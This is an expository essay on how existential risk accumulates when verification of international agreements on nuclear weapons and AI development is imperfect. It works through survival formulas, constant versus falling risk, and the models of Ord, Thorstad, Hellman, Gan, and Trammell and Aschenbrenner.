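# Imperfect Verification and the Risk That Accumulates After the Time of Perils

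## Per-period risk, verification and the meaning of an exit

An existential catastrophe, in Nick Bostrom's definition, is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of what that life could have become (quoted in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, 2023). Some estimates of the risk are high. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds of civilizational collapse by the same date, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and they do not all concern the same event.

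The phrase "time of perils" comes from Carl Sagan. He suggested that on many worlds, intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and find that this knowledge can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through the time of perils, while others perish. The time of perils hypothesis, which builds on this story, is that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The risk that remains afterwards is the post-peril risk.

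Thorstad doubts that risk will fall. People usually consider the present dangerous because new technology has given them the means to destroy themselves, and future technology will probably give them more. Anyone who expects risk to fall therefore needs to explain what will reduce it. One candidate is cooperation between rival powers, which fits Sagan's wording about limits, since treaties set them. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that several schools of international relations predict global institutions able to settle disputes between states. Such institutions would make great-power war less likely, slow arms races and make it easier to act together against pandemics or climate change.

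Thorstad thinks unity would reduce risk by far less than the time of perils hypothesis requires. Some countries already hold 5 percent or more of the world's population, so merging all countries into one actor would enlarge the group it cares about by a factor of twenty at most. Jebari and Adler reply that unity works by removing the reasons for war and arms racing, regardless of how many people each actor represents. They seem right about the mechanism, but they give no figure for the reduction, which they call difficult to predict, and they allow that the risk may not reach zero. It therefore matters how the risk that remains under cooperation changes from century to century.

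### How a yearly risk adds up

Per-period risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year or century, given that none has happened before it. The condition at the end of that definition makes the arithmetic simple. To get through three centuries, humanity has to get through the first, then the second having survived the first, then the third having survived both. The chances multiply. If the risks in successive periods are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of surviving n periods is

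(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

The formula does not assume that the periods are independent, because each r is conditional on survival up to that point.

A risk figure means nothing without a period. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore gives a yearly figure rather than "the probability of a nuclear war." Reasoning from near misses, above all the Cuban missile crisis, he puts the risk of major nuclear war on the order of 1 percent a year, meaning anywhere from a third of a percent to 3 percent. Over the 85 years a child born today can expect to live, that range comes to a risk of 25 to 92 percent. Over a century at 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the risk is 63 percent. (Calculations with no source named, here and later, are this reference's own.) These are not estimates of existential risk, since a major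 nuclear war might well fall short of an existential catastrophe, but they show how quickly a yearly risk that sounds small accumulates.

Ord's risk of one in six per century can likewise be converted to an annual risk of about 0.18 percent, or one in 550. Jebari and Adler extend his figure to a thousand years and get 84 percent, whereas adding the risks for each century would give an impossible 167 percent. Adding comes close when the total is small. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, uses a monthly risk, and 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 percent, while the true chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent.

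Risk also varies much more over time than a constant yearly rate implies. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the nuclear risk since 1955, though it was only 0.13 percent of that period. He uses a constant rate anyway, because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

### Two ways for verification to fail

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that agreements between rivals to restrain themselves need checking because some parties may see a strategic benefit in breaking them. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines verification in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as one party's ability to confirm the actions or claims of another. From here on, "verification regime" has a broader meaning that covers the inspections, sensors and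 data exchanges the parties use to check an agreement, and the rules for what they do when something looks wrong.

Gan describes one such proposal, Plan A of the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would pause frontier AI development in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training runs would take place only in audited facilities. If one side caught the other secretly advancing, it could restart its own program.

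Such a regime can make two kinds of error. One is a miss, a real violation that is not detected in time to respond. The miss rate is the chance of this, given that a violation is under way. A hidden plant counts as a miss if the satellite photograph of it arrives after the plant has finished its job. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of verification for the START treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which treated collecting information, judging whether cheating matters and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts a regime's chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of its weakest part, since a sensible cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely.

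The other error is a false alarm, in which a party that has kept the agreement is judged to be cheating. For example, chips that a company scrapped without paperwork could look like chips diverted to a secret site. The false-alarm rate is the chance of such an error per period. Unlike a miss, a false alarm can happen in any year, even one when nobody cheats.

The better a regime deters cheating, the weaker the evidence an alarm provides. Suppose somebody attempts to cheat in two years out of every hundred, inspectors catch nine attempts in ten, and a false alarm comes about once a century. Inspectors then raise nearly two true alarms for every false one. If stronger deterrence makes attempts ten times rarer and false alarms continue at the same rate, about 85 percent of all alarms are false. The people who must respond to an alarm may not know whether attempts are common or rare.

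### Where the remaining risk comes from

The per-period risk under a verification regime has four sources. The split is this reference's own bookkeeping, not an established scheme.

A party may violate the agreement undetected and cause a catastrophe. A false alarm may end cooperation between parties that were both complying, and the renewed rivalry may lead to catastrophe. The agreement may lapse because a government withdraws, a treaty expires or funding for inspections ends. Finally, the agreement does not cover some dangers, such as asteroids, states that never signed, or weapons the negotiators did not foresee.

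Invented numbers show how the parts combine.

| Source of catastrophe | Chance that it begins in a given year | Chance that it then ends in catastrophe | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | 2% attempted × 10% missed = 0.2% | 5% | 0.01% |
| False alarm | 1% raised × 10% wreck cooperation = 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Lapse of the agreement | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Dangers not covered | | | 0.01% |
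| Total | | | 0.05% |

A total risk of 0.05 percent a year compounds to 4.9 percent over a century and 39 percent over a thousand years. Sensors that never missed a violation would reduce the yearly total only to 0.04 percent, and an agreement that could not lapse would reduce it more. This ranking depends on the figures used, and nobody knows the true ones. But better detection directly reduces only the risk from missed violations, and if inspectors achieve it by treating weaker evidence as proof, it raises the risk from false alarms.

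The table simplifies by counting all the danger from a lapse in the year the lapse occurs, though it may lead to catastrophe decades later. The risks from missed violations, false alarms and dangers the regime doesn't cover, by contrast, arise while the regime is working as intended. Their sum is the residual rate, which in the example is 0.025 percent a year, half the total.

Lapse matters especially for the time of perils hypothesis, which requires the drop in risk to last. Jebari and Adler accept that the hypothesis might fail if global institutions were likely to unravel after a few centuries. They reply that several theorists expect such institutions to be stable, among them Alexander Wendt, who thinks only a world state can satisfy everyone's demand for recognition. Because no institution of this kind has ever existed, that prediction gives the hypothesis only limited support.

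Some risk remains even with full compliance. In Gan's illustrative scenario, two countries racing to build highly capable AI face an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 36-month pause that both keep reduces it to 2.3 percent. Risk remains because systems already in use stay dangerous during the pause and development resumes after it. This estimate also relies on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

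No published model appears to include both errors of verification, missed cheating and false findings of cheating, in a time of perils that lasts for centuries. Gan's comes closest. In that model, monitoring just strong enough to deter a secret advance would still let about 68 percent of such advances succeed. But the model covers only months and assumes that every finding of cheating is true, and Gan lists false findings among its omissions. For long-term risk, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* adds more elaborate patterns of risk over time to the model that Ord, Thorstad and Thomas Adamczewski developed. The work on long-term survival comes from philosophy and the study of nuclear war, while the work on the two errors comes from arms control. Their combination here is new and deserves less trust than the separate parts.

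### Three courses over time

Cooperation could lower the total risk per period once, after which it would stay constant. Thorstad's own model assumes a constant risk in the post-peril world. The total could instead fall towards zero, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, which Thorstad discusses, where richer societies spend more and more on safety. Or it could fall for a while and then stop at a floor, a level that more of the same safeguards cannot lower. The dangers an agreement does not cover would produce a floor if they held steady, since adding inspectors would not reduce them.

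These shapes are chosen partly for convenience. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the value of scientific research against the dangers it creates, assumes that the time of perils begins all at once. It describes this assumption as analytically convenient and acknowledges much uncertainty about the real shape. Constant risk has also been questioned. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* objects that a constant risk of one in n becomes wildly implausible far beyond n periods. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year, a species would have a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years.

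The courses can look alike for a long time. Suppose each begins at 1 percent a century. On the flat course it stays there, on the falling course it halves every century, and on the third it halves until it reaches a floor of 0.1 percent. The chances of survival are then:

| Time | Flat | Falling towards zero | Falling to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 90.4% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 10,000 years | 36.6% | 98.0% | 89.1% |
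| 100,000 years | 0.004% | 98.0% | 36.2% |

After a thousand years, longer than any arms-control treaty has lasted, a civilization whose risk levels off at a floor is half a percentage point less likely to have survived than one whose risk falls forever. After a hundred thousand years, the civilization whose risk keeps falling has almost certainly survived, and the other has more likely than not been destroyed.

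Which of these counts as an exit from the time of perils depends on what an exit should guarantee, and there are four views. The first is that a constant risk is never an exit, however low, because it only postpones the catastrophe. The second requires per-period risk to fall fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite, which leaves a real chance of surviving forever and comes close to what Ord calls existential security. The third is that a low and steady risk is enough, since nobody needs a guarantee that lasts forever. The fourth relies on automated enforcement, in the hope that machines that detect and stop violations without waiting for governments to agree could end the risk, whereas inspectors can only reduce it.

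## The view that a constant failure rate only postpones catastrophe

Suppose a verification regime works as designed indefinitely but leaves the same small chance of catastrophe every year. On the strictest of the four views, humanity is still in the time of perils and has only postponed catastrophe. The arithmetic is sound, and most of the disagreement is about whether the chance would stay the same for centuries.

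### Survival at a constant rate

If the chance of catastrophe is p in every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above zero this shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average wait comes from the same formula. Humanity certainly enters the first year, enters the second with probability 1 − p, enters the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these chances gives the average number of years up to and including the one in which catastrophe comes:

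1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

| Yearly risk | Average wait | Chance of surviving 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 36.6% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90.5% | 60.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

A civilization with a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe has almost the same chance of surviving 1,000 years as one with a 1 percent annual risk has of surviving 100. Cutting a constant annual risk to a tenth therefore makes the cumulative risk build up about ten times more slowly, but it still reaches the same level.

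The average wait makes the danger sound more distant than it is, because a few very long survivals pull the average up. At 1 percent a year, the average wait is 100 years, but catastrophe is more likely than not within 69. In *Rethinking National Security*, the Stanford engineer Hellman gives the example of a yearly risk of one in 500. The average wait is then 500 years, yet the risk over the 80-year life of a child born today is nearly one in six.

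If the failure rate is fixed and known, surviving a thousand years doesn't improve a civilization's prospects. Its risk of catastrophe over the next century and its average wait until catastrophe are the same as they were at the start. This is probably the best reason to deny that such a regime is an exit from the time of perils. Sagan wrote of civilizations that pass safely through a dangerous time, but a civilization with a constant failure rate remains in danger however long it survives.

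A varying failure rate also only postpones catastrophe, as long as the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level ε > 0, because the chance of surviving n years is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if the risk is 0.1 percent in ordinary years and 10 percent in one crisis year out of every fifty, then over long periods this amounts to a steady risk of about 0.31 percent a year. Someone who holds the strict view can therefore accept that some decades are far more dangerous than others.

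### Snow's certainty

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, delivered to an American audience in 1960, the British novelist C. P. Snow, a scientist by training and an official for twenty years, compared an imperfect arms agreement with none. The nuclear powers could restrict their armaments, beginning "just as a token" with an agreement to stop tests. Snow admitted that this course carried risks and that the United States would not get the 99.9 percent "security" it had been asking for. Without an agreement, he predicted, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called the first course a finite risk and the second a certainty of disaster, and said that "between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate."

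Snow did not explain the 99.9 percent figure. The test-ban talks of the time had stalled over inspection, so he most likely meant how confident Americans wanted to be of catching any cheating.

Later writers usually give a stronger version of the forecast. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) recalls Snow saying on the front page of the New York Times that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically reduced their arms. Snow did not use that phrase in the address. He appealed to "statistical truth" and predicted that some bombs would explode "through accident, or folly, or madness."

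Neither version came true. By 2005, as Schelling put it, Snow's certainty had been "compounded more than four times, and no nuclear war." Snow's forecast was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all but underground tests. But much of the course he feared happened anyway. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two superpowers' arsenals kept growing.

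Snow's mistake was his estimate of the rate. If "certainty" means a 99 percent chance within ten years, the yearly risk would have to be about 37 percent, and the chance of sixty years without a disaster would be one in a trillion. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, that chance is 55 percent. The peaceful record therefore refutes a forecast like Snow's but is consistent with expecting catastrophe within a few centuries.

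The strict view counts against Snow's own remedy. He compared a risk with a certainty, but a finite risk that recurs every year also becomes a near-certainty, given long enough. An imperfectly checked agreement would then only delay catastrophe, though the delay may be an excellent reason to sign it. Snow may not have thought delay was enough, since he presented the test ban as only a beginning.

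### Hellman's revolver

Hellman's 1985 article *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* extends this argument by modeling a world with two states, armed defense and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move in both directions. It went to war in 1914 and 1939 and returned to armed defense in 1918 and 1945. Hellman assumes that a nuclear world war would allow no return. In a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states with set probabilities, a state with no way out is called an absorbing state. If the system has the same nonzero chance of entering that state every year, it will eventually do so with probability one.

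Hellman illustrates this in *Nuclear War* with Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, and a fresh spin before each pull, the player has a 16.7 percent chance of dying on the first pull, 66.5 percent within six pulls and 97.4 percent within twenty. Hellman then gives the player a revolver with 600 chambers. Someone who plays once a day has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month and can expect to live a hundred times as long as with the six-chambered gun, but a player who never stops will still eventually die from a shot.

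Hellman counts many different events as pulls of the nuclear trigger, including small wars in which the superpowers back opposite sides, equipment failures, and drug or alcohol use by custodians of weapons. Some pulls are far more dangerous than others. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, which Hellman likens to a revolver with two or three chambers.

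This is why he thought the usual proposals were inadequate. A freeze on arsenals "would help, but would not change the inevitability." Cutting the world's 50,000 weapons by half would leave 25,000 potential accidents. Even abolition would leave the knowledge of how to build the weapons, and a war would create tremendous pressure to use it. Each measure lowers the chance of catastrophe in any given period but does not remove it. By the same reasoning, inspections that make a treaty more reliable would delay catastrophe without preventing it.

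Hellman's solution is a third state, a "world beyond war", in which humanity has made a total decision against war and cannot slip back. He lists satellites and seismic detectors that verify treaties among the technologies that make such a world possible. He admits he cannot prove that people are capable of reaching it, but recommends assuming that they are, because assuming the opposite guarantees failure.

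Hellman makes the world beyond war safe by definition, because he treats it as absorbing, meaning that it never ends, but he judges abolition by how people might actually behave under pressure. By that second standard, a world beyond war could also fail. Suppose it had a 0.01 percent chance each year of relapsing into ordinary power politics, after which war had a 1 percent chance each year. The average wait for war would be about 10,100 years, much the same as under a treaty that left a yearly risk of 0.01 percent. Anyone who refuses to call the treaty an exit should also refuse to call this world one. Only a chance of exactly zero would meet the strict standard, and nobody has shown that any human institution can offer that.

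Hellman later relaxed the standard. In his chapter on probabilistic risk assessment, he calls a failure rate of one in 100 million a year acceptable because it is comparable to the chance that an extinction-level asteroid hits Earth. By the revolver argument, that rate also makes catastrophe certain, after an average wait of 100 million years.

### What the future is worth at a constant risk

Thorstad's question in *High risk, low reward* is how much a risky future is worth, which allows for degrees where Hellman's argument does not. He starts from a Simple Model that he takes from Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and every catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then

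V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

In units of v, the value of the future is the average number of centuries until catastrophe minus one, because the century in which catastrophe occurs does not count. The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose somebody cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv. A 10 percent cut is therefore worth a tenth of one century's value whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.2 percent. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel.

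A lasting regime adds more value, though less than one might expect. If it removed all risk for N centuries and then lapsed, it would add only N centuries of value. If it permanently cut the risk per century from 20 percent to 2 percent, it would add 45 centuries of value. These figures depend on the Simple Model's assumption that the remaining risk never changes again.

Thorstad's time-of-perils model relaxes that assumption once. Risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops for good to a post-peril level q. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

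fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, and it is always small. The second is the chance that the action makes the difference and humanity then gets through the remaining perilous centuries, multiplied by the value of the safer world beyond them. With a 10 percent cut, a peril risk of 20 percent, two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or just under 16 centuries. Thorstad's results, in units of v, are:

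| Post-peril risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in the penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent. The formula and the table both give 16.)

The action's value falls sharply across the table, as the perils last longer. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of dying for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on getting through the day, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do. Down the table, each tenfold cut in post-peril risk makes the action about ten times as valuable, provided the perils are short.

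These levels are demanding. A risk of 0.1 percent a century is about one in 100,000 a year. The invented regime in the previous section has a total risk of 0.05 percent a year, or about 4.9 percent a century. In Thorstad's formula, with two perilous centuries, the 10 percent cut would then be worth about a third of one century.

Even if extinction is certain, the value of the future also depends on how much later centuries are worth. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, Thorstad's formula for the value of the future becomes v(1 − r)/r², so a tenfold fall in a lasting risk makes the future about a hundred times as valuable. If value grows by a constant factor each century, the expected total can be infinite. At a risk of 1 percent a century, this would take growth of only slightly more than 1 percent a century. Thorstad reasonably finds endless exponential growth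 implausible, noting that 2.1 percent annual growth would raise income per head above 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

Thorstad argues that political unity could raise the priority of safety at most twentyfold. For the United States, with a little over 4 percent of the world's people, the limit would be nearer 24, and for India or China it would be below seven. How much this limit matters depends on how far risk falls when safety gets higher priority. On the generous assumption that a twentyfold rise in priority cuts risk twentyfold, a risk of 20 percent a century would drop to 1 percent, the top row of the table. Reaching 0.1 percent would take a 200-fold fall and reaching 0.01 percent a 2,000-fold one, which is why Thorstad calls the effect orders of magnitude too small.

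But he does not explain how much giving risk a higher priority would reduce it. Twenty times the effort could cut the risk by much less than a factor of twenty, or by much more if it produced some decisive safeguard. Jebari and Adler replied that the limit also does not apply to what cooperation achieves by other means. The twentyfold figure is a fair objection to the hope that a united humanity would be safe because it cared more, but it does not limit how far verified agreements could lower risk.

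### Whether the rate would stay constant

The argument so far assumes that risk stays constant, or at least never falls below a fixed level above zero. In a 1985 article, Hellman claims that the outcome is the same even if the probability "varies with time." This is false in general, because catastrophe is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, and the number of chambers doubles after every pull. The danger never reaches zero, yet the player has about a 70 percent chance of never being shot.

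So the strict view needs a reason to think that risk will not keep falling. Hellman later defended using a constant rate because nobody can date the next crisis. That justifies using an average for planning, but it is not evidence that the average will stay the same for a thousand years. Thorstad mostly argues that existing reasons to expect a great fall in risk are weak, which is a good reason to doubt such a fall but far from proof that risk will level off.

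The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) attacks the comparison with coin flips because coin flips are independent, whereas the outcome of one crisis can change the odds of the next. Nuclear war, for example, was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. The article also repeats a calculation by advocates of abolition, in which a 1 percent chance of war every 40 years becomes 99 percent after 8,000 years. Even at a constant rate, the chance after 8,000 years would be 87 percent, and reaching 99 percent would take some 18,000 years.

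The objection about independence is only partly right, because the survival formula does not assume independence. Dependence can undermine the assumption that the yearly risks stay level, but only if its effect lasts. If leaders become careful after a crisis and careless again twenty years later, the risk goes up and down around an average, and the strict view still holds.

Schelling argues that the record of not using nuclear weapons has itself made their use less likely, an effect that might last. In 1953 Secretary of State Dulles wanted to "remove the taboo" on them. By 1964 President Johnson was speaking of "19 peril-filled years" without their use, as though the United States had an investment in that record to protect. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union would not even have considered using them to avoid a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan. If he is right, each decade without nuclear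 use makes the next one safer, so the failure rate is not constant. A verification regime might become safer in the same way if a false alarm did less damage after a century of honest compliance than in the second year of a treaty.

Schelling warned that the tradition might not survive and that new nuclear powers might not share it. He did not claim that it would keep strengthening. He also asked whether it could have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea or Nixon in Vietnam, and answered that "we do not know."

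## The view that steadily falling risk can be survived forever

If each decade without disaster makes the next one safer, the yearly risk falls and catastrophe may never come. For that to happen, the risk must fall fast enough that the risks of all future periods add up to a finite number. Such risks are called summable, and they leave humanity some chance of never suffering the catastrophe. On this view, an agreement between rivals ends the time of perils only if it makes the remaining risk summable.

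### The finite-sum condition

The condition applies when every per-period risk is below 100 percent. The proof has two halves.

Suppose the risks have an infinite sum. For any r between 0 and 1, 1 − r is at most e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. The chance of surviving n periods is the product of the terms 1 − r, so it is at most

e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

As n grows, the sum in the exponent grows without limit and the whole expression shrinks to zero. Survival forever is impossible.

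Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the risks after some period N add up to less than one half. If humanity survives through period N, the chance that catastrophe comes in a particular later period is at most that period's risk, because humanity also has to survive until then. The chance of catastrophe at some point after period N is therefore less than one half, so the chance of surviving all the later periods is more than one half. The chance of surviving the first N periods is a product of N positive numbers, so it is positive too. Multiplying the two chances gives a positive chance of surviving forever.

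By the same steps, if the risks add up to S, the chance that catastrophe ever comes lies between 1 − e^(−S) and S. For a sum of 5 percent, that is between 4.88 and 5 percent. A sum of 3 is also finite, but it leaves at most a 5 percent chance of survival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses 1 − e^(−S) for AI risk that varies continuously from month to month, for which it is exact.

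### How fast the risk must fall

Falling towards zero is not enough. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving n periods is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which shrinks to zero. If each of those risks is squared, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving n periods becomes (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). That never drops below one half.

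If risk falls in proportion to 1/tᵏ, where t counts the periods, its sum over all periods is finite only if k is greater than 1. If risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, the sum grows without limit. The table compares five courses of risk that all start at 1 percent a century.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | 1 million centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
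| Constant | 0.004% | virtually 0 | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth each century to a floor of 0.01% | 82.3% | virtually 0 | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t^1.1 | 94.6% | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Falls by a tenth each century, without a floor | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

A civilization whose risk falls as 1/t is more likely to survive 1,000 centuries than one whose risk falls by a tenth each century, because its risk drops faster at first. It is still certain to be destroyed eventually, but its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ centuries, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10⁸ centuries old. Failing the test can therefore matter very little in practice. A floor on the risk matters much sooner, because even a floor of 0.01 percent a century makes survival for a million centuries virtually impossible.

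Natural hazards also keep total risk above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the natural risk of existential catastrophe is below one in 870,000 a year. No arms agreement will remove that risk, and the paper defines survival as avoiding human-made catastrophes. Surviving forever has that narrower meaning here too.

### Reducing the risk by the same proportion each year

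Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. They assumed a starting yearly probability of war and a factor by which it falls each year. If the factor stays constant, the probability that war ever comes is less than 1, whatever the starting probability. If the yearly probability doesn't fall, or if the proportional reduction shrinks at a constant rate, the probability that war ever comes goes to 1.

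By the formula for a geometric series, a risk that starts at p and is multiplied by a constant factor q each year adds up to p/(1 − q). The Strategist quotes an example from the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 percent this year, and each year's is 80 percent of the last, the sum is 0.01/0.2, or 5 percent, which Garwin gives as the cumulative probability for all time. The exact figure is 4.9 percent. The same article repeats the warning that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true of the yearly risk, but the total from a 1 percent start would be only about 2 percent.

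Garwin's condition is much harder to meet than it sounds. After fifty years of such reductions, the risk of nuclear war would be about one in 7 million a year. Nobody has described an arrangement between nuclear powers that could be trusted to keep the risk that low.

It is less obvious why shrinking reductions fail, since the risk still falls every year. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and drops by 20 percent in the first year, 18 percent in the second and 16.2 percent in the third, with each reduction nine-tenths of the one before. The reductions add up to a finite number (200 percent), so the risk never gets close to zero, for the same reason that a civilization whose yearly risks have a finite sum keeps some chance of surviving forever. Here the risk levels off at a floor of about 0.12 percent a year, where the average wait for war is about 830 years. If the reductions shrank by a fixed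 amount each year instead, they would eventually reach zero, and the risk would again level off above zero.

A verification regime could improve more and more slowly and still pass the test, as long as its percentage reductions in risk don't shrink too quickly. A risk that falls as 1/t² drops by about 2 percent between year 100 and year 101, and by only 0.2 percent between year 1,000 and year 1,001, yet its sum over all years is finite.

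Avenhaus and colleagues also calculated how the starting probability trades off against the reduction factor, and stress the importance of the factor. Some examples show why:

| Risk in the first year | Reduction each year | Chance that war ever comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |

A world that starts with a 10 percent annual risk and cuts it by a fifth each year is safer in the long run than one that starts at 1 percent and cuts it by a hundredth each year. An agreement between rivals that starts with a modest step and leads to steady improvement can therefore be worth more than one that makes a large cut and never improves on it.

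### Existential security and the risk budget

Ord defines existential security as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In his book *The Precipice*, he says that reaching it means bringing this century's risk down to a very low level and then continuing to reduce it, so that the total risk over the whole future stays small. He does not require zero risk, which he regards as an impossible target and possibly a harmful one.

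His example starts with a risk of 1 percent a century. If the risk stayed there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already existed. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the previous century's (1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on), the risks would add up to 10 percent and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5 percent.

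Ord compares this to a budget. Humanity has a fixed amount of risk to spend over its whole future and cannot add to it, so whatever one generation spends leaves less for the others. Delaying the fall in risk also uses up the budget. If the risk in his example stayed at 1 percent for five extra centuries before falling, the chance of lasting survival would drop from 90.5 to 86 percent.

Ord gives two reasons why constant effort, rather than ever greater effort, might be enough to keep risk falling. First, some work protects many later centuries at once, such as building institutions, learning how catastrophes happen and encouraging prudence and patience. Second, the number of new man-made dangers may be limited, because humanity will stop adding new risks if technology reaches a ceiling.

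Gan's model of AI development makes the first reason precise. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and each fixed addition to the stock halves the risk from AI of a given capability. In his scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety takes 2.9 months to halve the risk. If research kept adding to the stock at a steady pace while the danger it had to control stayed the same, the risk would fall by a constant proportion in each period and so would be summable.

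But Gan acknowledges that knowledge can lose its value when the systems it was meant for are replaced. Suppose a civilization learns enough each century to halve its risk once more, but also loses a tenth of what it knew. With constant effort, its stock of knowledge levels off at ten halvings, which cuts the risk about a thousandfold and no further. Ord's first reason therefore holds only if knowledge and institutions last, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

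A technological ceiling alone would not make risk summable either. It would stop new dangers from appearing, but the existing ones would stay at whatever level they had reached unless safeguards kept improving.

For a verification regime to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, the yearly risks from each source must add up to a finite total, because a single source that fails this test makes the overall sum infinite. If all four sources of the invented regime's 0.05 percent yearly risk fell by a tenth each year, the risk of catastrophe over the whole future would be about 0.5 percent. If they fell by a tenth each century, it would be 39 percent. If the parties eliminated every source except the dangers that the agreement does not cover, and those stayed at 0.01 percent a year, catastrophe would still eventually be certain. Adding separate methods of detection might make the risk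 from missed violations fall fast enough, unless new ways of cheating cancelled the gain.

### How growth could pay for safety

Ord gives reasons to hope that risk will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to derive the fall from economics. In their 2024 paper, technology sets the most that society can consume, A, which grows at a constant rate. Society consumes a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is

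δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale. Since α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. The model also takes β to be greater than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety would bring the risk down. Without that assumption, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

A planner chooses x at each moment to give people the best expected lives, discounting the future at some rate. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up none of it and risk rises with technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. At some point, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and risk begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential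 risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists expect for pollution.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. On the planner's best path, the benefit of raising consumption by 1 percent equals the harm from the extra risk. That harm is proportional to the risk times the value of the future. There are three cases.

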